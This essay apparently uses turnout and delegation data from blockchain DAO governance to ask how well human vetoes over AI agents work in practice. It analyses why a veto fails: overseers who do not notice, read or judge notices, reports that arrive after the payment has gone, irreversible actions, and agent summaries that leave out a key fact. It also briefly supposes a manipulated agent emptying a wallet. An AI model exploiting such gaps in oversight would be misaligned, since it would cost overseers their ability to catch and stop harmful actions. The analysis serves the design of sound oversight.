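# Low turnout in blockchain governance as evidence about human vetoes over AI agents

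## How token votes and vetoes work, and what they could show about AI oversight

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that keeps its rules and money in programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can quietly rewrite it. These programs, called smart contracts, run automatically when the conditions in their code are met. Members vote on changes with governance tokens, which anyone can buy and sell and which usually carry one vote each. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, compares most DAOs to public companies, where shareholders also vote in proportion to what they own. In a DAO, though, software counts the votes and can carry out the result itself.

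Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) date from 2016 and spread in the summer of 2020, when financial services such as Compound (lending) and Uniswap (token exchange) issued governance tokens. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes DAOs that set interest rates, fund scientific research, buy digital art and invest in start-ups.

This is relevant to AI because a DAO has already operated for years, with money at stake, under an arrangement that people now propose for AI agents, in which software acts and a scattered group of humans has the right to stop it. Public records show how often those humans check what the software is doing.

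### One proposal, from forum post to execution

A hypothetical DAO runs a lending service and has issued ten million tokens. One member wants it to pay an outside firm two million dollars for better price data.

The member starts with a post on the DAO's forum, where people argue about the price and the firm. This discussion isn't binding. Many DAOs then vote off-chain, on a platform such as Snapshot, so that voters don't have to pay the transaction fees of a blockchain vote. But as Balietti and colleagues point out, the DAO may fail to honor the result, because no smart contract enforces it.

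The binding stage begins when somebody submits the proposal to the DAO's voting contract. Many protocols require the proposer to control the votes of 1% of all tokens, according to *Compound Governor*, a documentation page from Tally, a company that runs a voting interface. In the invented DAO, that is 100,000 tokens. Few members own that many, but a proposer can also count tokens whose votes other holders have assigned to them. An address that votes with other people's tokens is called a delegate. The holders still own those tokens and can sell them. Some DAOs delay voting briefly so that holders can change their delegate first.

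Voting then runs for a fixed period, about two and a half days at Compound and seven at Uniswap, according to Tally. Voters choose for, against or abstain. To pass, the proposal needs a majority and a quorum, the minimum voting power that must take part for the vote to count. Compound's quorum is 4% of all tokens, and only yes votes count toward it. Under that rule, the invented proposal would pass with 450,000 votes for and 200,000 against, even if the holders of the other 93.5% of tokens did not vote.

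Whether a proposal passes can depend on how the rules count abstentions. Suppose 350,000 votes are cast for a proposal and 50,000 against, with 100,000 abstaining. Under Compound's rule the proposal fails, because it needs 400,000 votes in favor. OpenZeppelin's widely used software counts abstentions toward the quorum by default, so the same votes would pass it. Under that default, abstaining, unlike not voting, can help a proposal pass, though both might look like indifference.

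A successful proposal next enters a timelock, a fixed delay between approval and execution. Most governance systems set it at two days, according to Tally's *OpenZeppelin Governor*, so that users can withdraw their funds if they think the proposal is malicious. The timelock is optional in OpenZeppelin's software, but when a DAO uses one, the timelock contract itself holds the assets and executes the decision. After the two days, the contract can release the two million dollars, and no later vote can reverse the payment.

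The timelock gives people time to leave, but not the power to stop the payment. Members who discover during those two days that the outside firm is a fraud could try to pass a second proposal cancelling the first. But a new vote takes two and a half days at the shortest of the periods above, and then waits in its own timelock, so the cancellation would come too late. For this reason, some DAOs also appoint a guardian, a person or small committee who can pause or cancel actions without a general vote. The committee often works through a multi-signature wallet, an account that can act only when enough of its keyholders sign. OpenZeppelin's *Governance* documentation also calls this minimum number of confirmations a quorum, but it is a count of signers rather than a share of tokens. In a four-of-seven wallet, any four keyholders can act without the other three.

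A proposal takes between four and a half and nine days from submission to payment, plus any delay before voting, so a token holder who checks in once every two weeks can miss the whole process.

### An agent acts and people may veto

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using outside tools. It can search, write and run code, send messages, and make payments. Agents are now usually built on large language models. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey by Algithami (2026), lists managing portfolios, managing treasuries, and voting in DAOs among the jobs such agents could do.

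An AI agent may take thousands of steps, and nobody can approve every one. A common compromise is to let the agent work but give people a right of veto. Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers and moves cash between accounts. Nine employees receive a weekly report, plus a notice whenever the agent plans a payment above some limit. The payment is then held for a 48-hour objection window. If at least three of the nine employees object in that time, they meet the veto threshold and the agent must cancel the payment.

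On paper this gives nine people control over the agent. In practice a veto succeeds only if five things happen in order:

1. Notice. Word of the action has to reach the overseer, which fails if the agent's report leaves it out or if the message lands in a folder nobody opens.
2. Read. The overseer must open the notice and take in what it describes. An email client can log the opening, but hardly the taking in.
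3. Judge. The overseer has to recognize the action as harmful. The share of harmful actions that an overseer refuses on being shown them is the detection rate, and it can be low even in people who read every word.
4. Gather enough objectors. One alarmed employee is not enough when the threshold is three. That employee has to find two more and convince them.
5. Stop the action in time. The objections must arrive before the window closes, and the system must then actually obey them.

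A veto succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If there are five steps and each works 80% of the time, the veto works about 33% of the time (0.8^5), and about two in three harmful actions go through. Improving one step does little when another usually fails, so training judges better would barely help if almost nobody opened the notices.

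Many schemes rely on periodic reports, which can arrive too late for a veto. Suppose the company drops the notices and keeps only the weekly report, while the delay before each payment stays at two days. A payment that the agent schedules at a random moment will still be pending when the next report arrives only if that report is less than two days away. The chance of that is two in seven, or 29%, so even people who read every report immediately would learn of most payments after the money had gone.

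If an action takes effect without delay, people cannot veto it and can only object afterwards. Algithami stresses this for agents on blockchains, where a manipulated agent could empty a wallet before any human had time to intervene. According to the survey, an error in a call to an ordinary web service typically produces wrong information, while an error in a blockchain transaction can cause a permanent loss. Many actions that agents take elsewhere are easier to undo, such as changes to a company's code, but some, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed.

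### What silence does

Every such scheme needs a rule for what happens when nobody responds. The action either goes ahead (pass by default) or does not (stop by default).

The effect of low turnout depends on the default. Suppose only two of the nine employees read their notices when the agent has two payments pending, the monthly payroll and a large transfer to a fraudster. Both readers judge both payments correctly. If payments pass by default and three objections are needed to stop one, the payroll goes out, but so does the fraudulent transfer, because it draws only two objections. If payments stop by default and three approvals are needed to release one, the fraudster gets nothing, but the staff don't get paid either, because the payroll receives only two approvals.

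Stopping an AI agent's actions by default unless enough overseers approve them is not necessarily safe. A company that misses payroll because too few overseers approved it will soon lower the threshold or tell someone to click "approve" on everything, which removes the check. A good design should stop most harmful actions without halting ordinary work, even when few overseers are paying attention.

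DAOs apply both defaults to the same proposal. During the vote, the default is to stop, because a proposal that nobody supports fails. The quorum determines how strong that protection is, and at 4% a proposal can pass with rather little support while everyone else stays silent. Once the proposal has passed and is in the timelock, the default reverses, and it will execute unless someone with the power to cancel it does so. Low turnout can therefore block a good proposal during the vote or let a bad one execute after the timelock, and it is impossible to tell from the turnout figure alone which happened.

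### Buterin's diagnosis

In a post on X on 19 January 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the blockchain on which many DAOs run, called for more DAOs, but "different and better" ones. He thought that having token holders vote on a treasury was workable but inefficient and open to capture, and that it did nothing about the weaknesses of human politics. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026), he singled out two barriers to something better: a lack of privacy, which turns governance into "a social game", and decision fatigue. If people are asked to decide something every week, he wrote, the first month goes well, but "over time willingness to participate, and even to stay informed, declines."

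In a second post, on 21 February, Buterin focused on attention. He wrote that DAOs face many thousands of decisions across many fields, and that few members have the time or training to master even one of those fields (quoted in Rodrigues, 2026, *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*). He called this "the attention problem" and proposed personal AI models as the remedy. Another news account of the post, *Personal AI Could Replace Delegates In Crypto Governance, Says Ethereum Co-Founder*, reports that he sees limited human attention, more than participation as such, as the main barrier to good decentralized decisions.

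The two posts describe different failures. People who no longer stay informed drop out at the first two steps of a veto, noticing and reading. Those who lack the skill to assess a proposal may read it carefully and still fail at the third step, assessing it. Reminders or fewer votes might help with fatigue but would not supply the missing expertise. Buterin seems to mean both failures. By 8 March he was asking more broadly when it makes sense to build "democratic things" at all. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Questions the “Democracy” of Web3 Governance* reproduces part of that post.

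He is very well placed to judge, but the press accounts of his posts include no measurements to support his opinion. Others in the industry blame something else. Weiss reports a venture investor's view that "direct democracy is a bad idea", and also the old charge of "decentralization theater", which is that if a few large holders decide every vote, the others take part only for show. This offers an alternative to fatigue as an explanation for low turnout, since small holders may not vote because they expect large ones to decide the result anyway. The difference matters for AI because an overseer with a working veto is not outweighed in this way, whereas fatigue could affect anyone who has to read hundreds of notices.

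### The inference, and why DAOs can test it

Token holders in DAOs have money at stake, free access to the proposals and a formal right to refuse them. The argument about AI oversight is roughly that if they still rarely vote, a human veto over an AI agent may have little effect in practice when it depends on similar attention.

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) calls DAO governance "unusually observable" because researchers can often rebuild proposal histories, votes, delegations and executions from public records. They can therefore calculate turnout, the votes cast as a share of token supply, without relying on self-reports. Few companies publish comparable records of who reads their internal alerts. DAOs also face real attackers, whom a laboratory study of oversight would have to simulate. DAOs managed about $24 billion in February 2024, according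 to a count cited in *The rise and fall of DAOstack*, and that money attracts people who look for weak voting rules to exploit for profit.

The record identifies voters only by address, and one person may control several addresses while one address may act for a whole firm. Many of the organizations in the record are also inactive. When Madhwal and colleagues queried the voting platform Tally in October 2026, it returned 7,864 organizations, of which only 3,234 had ever recorded a proposal. After they removed tests and duplicates and kept only tokens they could match to market data, 54 DAOs remained, and 25 of those had concluded a proposal in the previous year. Statistics about "DAOs" thus tend to describe the few that lasted long enough to have a market price.

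Low turnout among token voters may be poor evidence of how appointed overseers of AI agents would behave, because token voters bought a tradable asset and never accepted a duty to watch anything.

Low turnout is compatible both with a veto that works and with one that no longer does. Holders may stay silent because the proposals are fine, or because they trust somebody else to watch for harmful ones and object. A working veto can go unused, just as a working fire alarm can. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know why people stay away and what happened when harmful proposals came up.

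## How many token holders vote, and why most do not

In the median DAO, an average vote uses 4.3% of all tokens. Madhwal and colleagues could calculate turnout for 50 of their 54 DAOs. For each, they averaged the votes cast on up to 20 of its latest completed proposals and divided by the total token supply. Mean turnout was 9.4%, but a few DAOs with very high turnout raise the mean (one reached 100%), so the median describes an ordinary DAO better.

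Madhwal and colleagues also counted voters. In the voting software that Tally tracks, a token carries no vote until its holder assigns it to an address, which can be the holder's own. The list of registered delegates therefore includes both full-time representatives and ordinary holders who assigned their tokens to themselves. In the median DAO, the number of addresses voting on a recent proposal was 3.2% of the number on that list. This is low, since everyone on the list had either prepared to vote or been chosen by another holder to do so. But the list can include addresses whose owners left long ago, and they compared past voters with the list as it stood in October 2026. The share among delegates who are still interested is probably higher.

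In 11 of the 54 DAOs, the quorum exceeded the total votes that holders had delegated, so proposals could no longer pass even if every delegate voted. Neither a thief nor the DAO's own developers could get a payment approved.

### One vote, four turnout figures

Other published figures run from about 1% to 30%, and much of the spread comes from what researchers divide by. Suppose 20,000 addresses hold the invented lending DAO's ten million tokens. The DAO's treasury has two million, exchanges hold three million for their customers, and the owners of the other five million have activated 1.5 million for voting. If 200 addresses cast 450,000 votes, turnout is 4.5% of supply, 9% of the tokens outside the treasury and the exchanges, 30% of the tokens activated for voting, and 1% of addresses.

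All four figures are correct. The share of tokens voted determines whether a quorum counted in tokens is met. When any three of an AI agent's nine overseers can stop a payment, the relevant figure is the count of people, which is often the lowest of the four.

The published studies measure participation differently. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) counts a member as active after a single vote or proposal, which is a generous standard. *QOC DAO* (2025) repeats an earlier study's estimate, which covers only "critical votes". Balietti and colleagues collect several older results.

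| Source | What it counts | As a share of | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balietti and colleagues, citing earlier work | active voters in the latest votes studied | eligible voters | 1 to 2% |
| Madhwal and colleagues | addresses voting on recent proposals | registered delegates | 3.2% (median) |
| *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* | members with at least one vote or proposal | all members | 4.16% (median) |
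| Madhwal and colleagues | tokens voted on recent proposals | token supply | 4.3% (median) |
| Balietti and colleagues, citing earlier work | tokens voted at Uniswap and Compound | all tokens | under 10% (average) |
| *QOC DAO*, citing earlier work | token holders in critical votes | all token holders | 20 to 30% |

Some tokens go unvoted for reasons other than inattention. Exchanges such as Binance and Coinbase hold large amounts of governance tokens and could vote with them but, according to Balietti and colleagues, never have. The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim* puts Uniswap's delegation rate at 27%, the highest among the protocols that the European Central Bank's researchers examined. Where only delegated tokens can vote, turnout cannot exceed the delegation rate. But idle tokens can explain only part of the low turnout. Even if half the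 median DAO's supply sat in treasuries and on exchanges, turnout among the remaining tokens would be 8.6%, twice the rate for the whole supply.

The choice of DAOs also affects measured turnout. Madhwal and colleagues left out DAOs that vote only off-chain, so their median may understate turnout when voting is free. They also included only DAOs whose tokens have a market price, which probably raises the median. For the inactive DAOs, more than half of the sample, "recent" turnout means turnout on the last proposals before the DAO became inactive.

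Turnout seems to depend on a DAO's size when researchers count people rather than tokens. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* describes higher participation in smaller DAOs, and in the group where more than 40% of members were active, median participation was 98%. Madhwal and colleagues, who counted tokens, found almost no correlation between turnout and the market value of a DAO's tokens (0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1). That test covered only 27 DAOs, too few to detect anything but a strong relationship. Both results could be true if large DAOs attract many small holders who own little of the supply and never vote.

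*The Illusion of Democracy* (Liu, 2025) has the largest sample, with more than 4,963 voting events, and combines statistics with qualitative work. It concludes that DAOs are "inherently susceptible" to low participation, which may leave decisions to a few. The finding matters legally because whether a token counts as a security can depend on whether its holders actually make decisions together. Every dataset above supports the claim that participation is low, but it is harder to establish from existing DAOs that this is inherent, because most of them use one vote per token and pay nobody to read proposals.

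Balietti and colleagues cite an average participation rate of 6.3% in DAOs, compared with 70 to 80% in traditional corporations. But shareholders usually have one short list of questions to vote on each year, while a DAO may put up a new proposal every week.

### What reading is worth to a small holder

Not reading can be a sensible choice. Economists call it rational ignorance, and Anthony Downs applied the idea to elections in 1957. A holder who cares only about money should study a proposal if

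*p* × *G* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that this holder's votes decide the result, *G* is what the holder personally gains if the right side wins, and *c* is the cost of reading.

Suppose the firm that the invented DAO would pay two million dollars for price data is a fraud. A holder with 1,000 tokens owns 0.01% of the supply, so losing the two million dollars costs that holder $200. Checking the firm takes two hours, which the holder values at $60. Suppose also that the other voters could end up anywhere between 500,000 votes ahead for "yes" and 500,000 ahead for "no", with every margin equally likely. Then *p*, the chance that the holder's 1,000 votes change the result, is one in a thousand. Checking the firm is therefore worth 0.1% of $200, or 20 cents, which is far less than the $60 of time it takes.

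A holder with 400,000 tokens stands to lose $80,000 and has a 40% chance of being decisive, so reading is worth $32,000. Both *p* and *G* are proportional to the holding, so the value of reading grows with the square of the holding, and having ten times the tokens makes reading a hundred times as valuable. In this example, reading becomes worthwhile at about 17,300 tokens.

That calculation still overstates the value of reading, because it assumes that the holder already suspects this proposal. If only one proposal in 50 is harmful and nobody can tell which without reading, the expected value of reading any one of them falls by a factor of 50. Reading is then worthwhile only for someone with more than roughly 122,000 tokens, or 1.2% of all tokens in existence.

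Some evidence supports small values of *p*. *Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2024) finds that in most votes at Aave, Compound, Lido and Uniswap, very few active voters could have swung the result. An ordinary holder there can reasonably expect somebody else to decide.

But this can't be the whole explanation. The same arithmetic gives large holders a strong reason to read and vote, and ownership of governance tokens is highly concentrated. If only small holders abstained, turnout measured in tokens would be high, but it is 4.3%. Treasuries and exchanges account for part of the gap. Balietti and colleagues also cite evidence that people with enough votes to change an outcome rarely use them. They have a large *p* and, presumably, a large *G*. Either reading costs them much more than $60, or they trust someone else to do it, or they don't use this arithmetic to decide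 whether to vote.

An employee who can veto an AI agent's payments is harder to outvote than a token holder. But the money belongs to the company, so *G* may be close to zero for the employee unless the employer assigns someone to check the payments.

### More proposals, fewer extra voters

Buterin's explanation was fatigue, which is a claim about *c*, because each new proposal adds to the ones voters already face. *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (Tchuente, 2026) tested a version of this explanation using records of 136 DAOs from the second quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2022. The data contained 686 observations, each covering one DAO in one quarter. The medians were seven proposals and about 124 active voters, counting anyone who voted at least once that quarter as active.

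He then fitted this equation, for DAO *i* in quarter *t*:

ln(voters) = *a*ᵢ + *g*ₜ + β₁*x* + β₂ max(*x* − *k*, 0) + error, where *x* = ln(1 + proposals)

The fixed effect *a*ᵢ absorbs whatever stays constant about a DAO, such as its fame, and *g*ₜ absorbs whatever affects every DAO in a quarter, such as a market crash. The regression therefore compares each DAO with itself, testing whether it has more voters than usual when it has more proposals than usual. Because voters and proposals are both in logarithms, β₁ is roughly an elasticity, the percentage rise in voters that goes with a 1% rise in proposals. The last term changes the elasticity to β₁ + β₂ above the cutoff *k*. Tchuente chose *k* by trying values across the middle 80% of the data and keeping the one that fitted best.

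The best cutoff between quiet and busy DAOs was about 9.4 proposals a quarter. The elasticity of active voters with respect to proposals is 1.10 below the cutoff and 0.60 above it. Doubling the number of proposals (strictly, proposals plus one) is therefore associated with about 115% more active voters in a quiet DAO and about 52% more in a busy one, where the number of voters still rises but more slowly than the number of proposals.

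Tchuente also looked at how concentrated the votes cast were among voters. Concentration fell slightly as the number of proposals rose to roughly 17 a quarter, then began to increase. This reversal was statistically significant on an index covering all voters, but not for the combined share of the top three voters.

He presents all this as descriptive evidence, mainly because proposals do not arrive at random. A quarter with many proposals may also have a bitter dispute or a raid on the treasury, either of which could raise or lower turnout. Causation could also run the other way, since active members write more proposals. Fixed effects do not remove these problems, because disputes, raids and member activity change within a DAO from one quarter to the next.

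Another problem is that Tchuente counts someone who votes on one proposal in a quarter the same as someone who votes on thirty. If 1,000 holders each had a 5% chance of voting on any given proposal, independently and without ever getting tired, one proposal would produce 50 active voters, ten about 401, and forty about 871, because later proposals increasingly draw people who have already voted. In Tchuente's terms, the elasticity would be about 1.2 between one and ten proposals and 0.59 between ten and forty, which is close to what he found. Real voters don't decide independently and at random, so this doesn't refute him, but the curve should flatten with or without fatigue. A better test would follow the same addresses and check whether each votes on a smaller share of proposals as the number of proposals rises.

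The cutoff of 9.4 proposals a quarter is very uncertain. When Tchuente repeated the estimate on 300 resampled sets of DAOs, the middle 95% of the results ran from about 2 to 34. The reported p-value for the kink, 0.012, was calculated as if the cutoff were known in advance, although a search picked it, so it probably overstates the certainty. The figure shouldn't be applied to notices from an AI agent, which could send that many in a morning.

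### Turnout without scrutiny

One group of DAOs has solved the turnout problem, at least on paper. They run on the Internet Computer, a blockchain whose standard DAO software is called the Service Nervous System (SNS). Okutan, Schmid and Pignolet (2025), in *Democracy for DAOs*, studied more than 3,000 proposals in 14 of them and found average participation of 64%, with no DAO below about 54%. Participation held steady or rose over time. (Pignolet works for DFINITY, the foundation behind the Internet Computer.)

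Turnout is again higher partly because the denominator includes only tokens that holders have locked up for voting. Voting is also free and earns rewards. The most important difference is a feature called following. An owner picks a group of other accounts for each topic, and when a majority of them agree, the owner's account automatically votes the same way. If an owner follows three accounts and two vote yes, the owner's account also votes yes, even if the owner has never looked at the proposal. The 64% counts these automatic votes the same as votes from people who studied the code.

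Participation was typically lower on "critical" proposals, which include payments from the treasury. Okutan and colleagues think this is probably because following takes more effort to set up for those proposals. This suggests that the figure largely measures whether people have set up following, since people who were reading each proposal would hardly need it to find the important ones.

Decisions also took only 27 hours on average, although voting on ordinary proposals stays open for four to eight days by default. A proposal passes as soon as more than half of all voting power supports it, and automatic votes can supply that majority almost immediately. Automatic voting therefore raises turnout but shortens the time people have to object. Someone who has the right to vote on everything but checks in only twice a week will find many of the votes already over.

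Voters in these DAOs approved nearly everything, with an average of 96.8% in favor. None of the 14 DAOs ever rejected an upgrade of its own SNS software. The only critical proposals that voters turned down were transfers from the treasury, so at least some people were evidently checking those transfers. The lack of rejected upgrades could mean that the developers did careful work or that few voters can read code, and we can't tell which from the votes.

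Low turnout can also hide real scrutiny. In the forum thread *Lido Governance Health*, an analytics firm points out that only about 170 of the more than 32,500 followers of Lido, a service that pools deposits of Ethereum's currency, vote. One participant replied that Lido had designed its delegate program for quality over quantity, because the decisions are complex and few people can give them sustained attention. Another, who runs servers for Lido, wrote that much of the discussion happens in private chats and closed calls. A third complained that delegates vote on every proposal, including ones outside their competence. These are forum opinions, and the firm that started the thread sells governance audits, but they describe things turnout doesn't measure. The blockchain doesn't record who read a proposal or whether someone talked the proposer out of a bad idea over the phone.

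Better signs of scrutiny would be questions the proposer has to answer, amendments, conditional approvals, and occasional refusals.

### Curve refuses its founder

In August 2024 Michael Egorov, the founder of Curve, a large decentralized exchange, asked its DAO for over 21 million of its CRV tokens, then worth about $6.3 million, to develop the exchange. Nearly 91% of the votes were in favor. In December 2025 he asked for 17.4 million CRV, worth about $6.2 million, for Swiss Stake, the company he manages and Curve's main developer. This time 54.46% of the votes were against, according to The Defiant's *Curve DAO Rejects $6.2 Million Swiss Stake Funding Proposal*.

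Members who objected wanted to know how Swiss Stake had spent earlier money, and some suggested paying in installments. One person replying to the *Funding proposal for Swiss Stake AG* suggested that Yield Basis, a protocol that uses Curve's technology, give Curve 20% of its revenue, which could then go toward paying Swiss Stake. The same person also suggested letting several teams compete for the work.

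Swiss Stake then amended its request. It split the grant in two, asked for 8,725,000 CRV for the first six months, froze hiring, and promised a review of its costs by the end of March 2026. The team at Yearn, a protocol that holds Curve votes on behalf of its users, agreed to support this but said it hoped costs would be 20 to 40% lower in the second half of the year. The DAO approved the amended plan.

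The scrutiny gave the objectors a review, payment in installments and a second chance to refuse, all of which are worth having, but it did not reduce the number of tokens requested. In its review, Swiss Stake (2026) concluded that its cost base was "already lean". After talks with the biggest voters, Swiss Stake then requested the second 8,725,000 CRV, plus another 2.5 million CRV and 520,000 of Curve's dollar-pegged tokens, because the price of CRV had fallen. In CRV alone, the two halves and the supplement come to almost 20 million, more than the amount the DAO had refused, though each token was by then worth less.

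The opposition came mostly from two organizations that read the proposal, disliked it and had enough votes to stop it, rather than from a surge of ordinary holders. According to The Defiant, addresses linked to Yearn and to Convex, another protocol that gathers Curve votes, cast nearly 90% of the votes against. The percentages for and against don't measure how many other holders took part.

In September 2026, by contrast, the same DAO handed the job of assessing its lending risks to a team called yRisk, with 536.9 million votes in favor and none against. The team's two contributors are also the main developers of Resupply, a protocol that lost $9.6 million to an exploit in June 2025. The Defiant's *Curve Hands Its Risk Mandate To Two Resupply Developers* points out that neither the proposal nor Curve's comparison of candidates mentioned this. Perhaps the large voters knew about the exploit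 and judged the team competent anyway. But one would expect somebody hiring a risk manager to raise a past exploit, and a single vote against would have been some evidence that somebody did.

The proposal left out a fact, and half a billion votes did not correct the omission. An overseer who approves an AI agent's payment based on the agent's own summary can similarly miss a fact that the summary leaves out.

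### Do dangerous proposals bring people out?

Low turnout on routine proposals would matter much less if holders voted in emergencies. The formula gives some reason to think they would, because a close public fight raises the chance of being decisive (*p*) and a threat to the whole treasury raises the personal stake (*G*). But holders must first learn that there is an emergency. A well-disguised theft looks like any other proposal, so until someone reads it and warns the others, *p* and *G* seem as small as usual. Turnout should therefore rise much more for open disputes than for concealed attacks.

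Few data show whether turnout rises when a vote is critical. Madhwal and colleagues average turnout over a DAO's recent proposals, which would hide a surge on any one of them, and Tchuente counts voters by quarter. *QOC DAO* cites turnout of 20 to 30% for critical votes, well above the usual figures, but without turnout for routine votes in the same DAOs, we can't tell whether the stakes made the difference. Okutan and colleagues compared types of proposal, but their results are hard to reconcile. They write that participation was typically lower on critical proposals than on other types, but also that "harmless" proposals, mostly non-binding motions, generally drew the least. The totals also include so many automatic votes that neither result is strong evidence of how people respond to danger.

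Unchained's *Crypto Has Seen Drama Over ENS, BonkDAO and VVV* describes two discouraging cases from 2026. The DAO of the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain addresses readable names, voted on whether to renew its Security Council. The outcome could affect who controls a treasury of more than $100 million. Nick Johnson, the founder of the company that develops ENS, used his own tokens to defeat the renewal, and turnout had dropped so far that a 3% stake was enough. At BonkDAO, attackers took about $20 million with one proposal and seven votes.

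The ENS vote is the more troubling case for anyone who expects voters to turn out against a dangerous proposal, because the danger was public. Jeff Lau, one of the project's founders, had warned that the treasury had become a honeypot without accountability. The BonkDAO vote is consistent with an attack that too few people noticed in time. But both cases made news because so few votes decided so much, and a dangerous proposal that drew a large turnout and failed would have attracted less coverage. Measuring how often large turnouts defeat dangerous proposals would require a list of harmful proposals that includes the defeated ones.

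## What delegation does to oversight

The usual argument for delegation is that if checking a proposal takes a small holder more effort than it is worth, the holder can leave the reading to a delegate who does it for hundreds of others as well.

In the earlier formula, delegation raises *p*, the chance of deciding the result, but not *G*, the personal stake. Suppose 399 holders with 1,000 tokens each assign their votes to a 400th holder of the same size. The delegate now casts 400,000 votes and has a 40% chance of deciding whether the DAO pays the fraudulent price-data firm, up from 0.1%. But the delegate still loses only $200 if the fraud succeeds, so checking the firm is worth $80, barely more than the $60 of time it takes. The same check was worth $32,000 to someone who owned all 400,000 tokens. If only one proposal in 50 is harmful, reading a proposal is worth an average of $1.60 to the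 delegate. A delegate who reads everything must have some other motive, such as pay or reputation.

### After the holder assigns the vote

A delegation usually lasts until the token holder changes it, even if the delegate stops voting. Many DAOs also fix each delegate's voting power when voting opens, so a holder who notices halfway through that the delegate is backing a bad proposal can't take the votes back in time.

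Researchers disagree about what happens to delegated votes when the holder sells the tokens. Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, write that at Uniswap the old delegate keeps the votes until the buyer claims them. According to Fabi, Laturnus and Rossello (2026), in *Delegated Control, Agency Conflicts and Endogenous Governance Cycles in Token-Based Platforms*, the delegate loses the votes as soon as the tokens leave the holder's wallet. Event counts in Messias and Ide (2025), *Fairness in Token Delegation*, support the second account. By June 2025 Uniswap's token contract had logged 56,695 changes of delegate but 174,636 changes in some delegate's vote total. One change of delegate alters at most two totals, so more than 61,000 of the changes in totals must have another cause, most likely tokens moving between wallets. Selling therefore seems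 to end old delegations, which would mean that the forgotten ones belong to people who keep their tokens and lose interest.

Making it easy to switch delegates may not help these people. On Cardano, a blockchain whose holders govern it through delegates, changing delegate costs only an ordinary transaction fee and takes effect within days. But Talmon and Elem (2026), in *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*, point out that this keeps delegates accountable only if holders monitor them, and holders may not do so when it takes a lot of effort. At Uniswap, Bongaerts and colleagues found no significant link between whether a vote was under way and how many votes holders had delegated. The researchers compare delegating to appointing an independent company director, a long-term choice that individual decisions rarely change.

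Some delegates never use the votes they are given. *The On-Chain and Off-Chain Mechanisms of DAO-to-DAO Voting* (2026) identified 38 delegations from one DAO to another, and in 22 of them the receiving DAO had never cast a vote. Those tokens appear to have a representative, but they count neither toward a quorum nor against a proposal.

Cardano has a rule for silent delegates. While a delegate counts as active, not voting has the same effect as voting no, and a delegate who casts no vote for about 100 days drops out of the count. Suppose a delegate with 40% of the active votes disappears. A payment from Cardano's treasury needs 67% of the votes that delegates don't explicitly abstain with, and the remaining delegates have only 60%, so every payment fails. Once the missing delegate drops out, 67% of what remains is enough, or about 40% of the original total. (A separate committee must approve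 payments too.)

The rule ends the deadlock by making proposals easier to pass, a danger Talmon and Elem acknowledge. In March 2026 only about 15.7% of circulating tokens were active in governance, so delegates representing about 10.5% of circulating tokens could approve a payment.

### How few delegates it takes

Suppose five delegates hold the invented lending DAO's 1.5 million activated tokens. A has 630,000 votes (42% of the total), B 375,000 (25%), C 240,000 (16%), D 150,000 (10%) and E 105,000 (7%). Madhwal and colleagues describe such distributions with several measures.

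The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists also use for market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = 0.42² + 0.25² + 0.16² + 0.10² + 0.07² = 0.279

It equals 1 when one delegate has every vote and approaches 0 when votes are spread thinly. Five equal delegates would score 0.2. The top-*k* share is the combined share of the *k* largest delegates, so the top-three share here is 83%. The governance Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of delegates who together hold half the delegated votes, which here is two (A and B).

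The effective quorum coalition is the number of delegates, counted from the largest, needed to reach the quorum. With a quorum of 4% of supply, or 400,000 votes, that number is one, because A alone has enough votes. If the DAO raised its quorum to 10%, the number would be two, and A and B together would clear the quorum by only 5,000 votes. At 20%, all five delegates together would fall short and nothing could pass.

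| Measure | Invented DAO | Median in Madhwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | 0.279 | 0.252 |
| Largest delegate's share | 42% | 41.6% |
| Top-five share | 100% | 88.7% |
| Top-ten share | 100% (only five delegates) | 97.8% |
| Governance Nakamoto coefficient | 2 | 2 |
| Effective quorum coalition | 1 | 1 |

The invented DAO is thus close to a typical one. The medians for shares, HHI and the Nakamoto coefficient cover 52 DAOs, and the quorum median covers the 38 where delegates could reach a quorum. In 11 other DAOs, the quorum exceeded all delegated votes, and the remaining five lacked usable data. In 24 of the 38, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. The same was true of 14 of the 23 that had recently concluded a proposal, so dormant DAOs don't explain the result.

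Votes are spread more widely in the best-known DAOs than in the median DAO. Messias and Ide found that it took 16 delegates at Uniswap and 13 at Compound to control half the delegated votes, but only one at ENS.

Madhwal and colleagues warn that meeting a quorum is different from passing a proposal, and that neither amounts to capture without evidence of what the delegate did. In the invented DAO, the other four delegates have 870,000 votes in total and can defeat A. But B and C together have only 615,000, so at least three of the four must notice the proposal and vote against it. The quorum exists to prevent decisions that hardly anyone has looked at. If one delegate can meet it alone, it offers no protection against that delegate's mistakes, and the only protection left during the vote is that enough of the others are watching.

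Because these figures count addresses rather than people, power may be even more concentrated than it looks.

### Who receives the votes

Token ownership is already very unequal, and in some DAOs delegation concentrates voting power further. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries on Ethereum. They read the contracts, measured voting power as of 1 September 2025, and compared the ten largest wallets by direct votes with the ten largest by delegated votes. In a fifth of the DAOs, the top ten by delegated votes held a share more than five percentage points larger than the top ten by direct votes. The gap was widest at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, at 19.5 points. In about 40% of the DAOs with delegation, the gap was negligible, apparently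 because few holders delegated.

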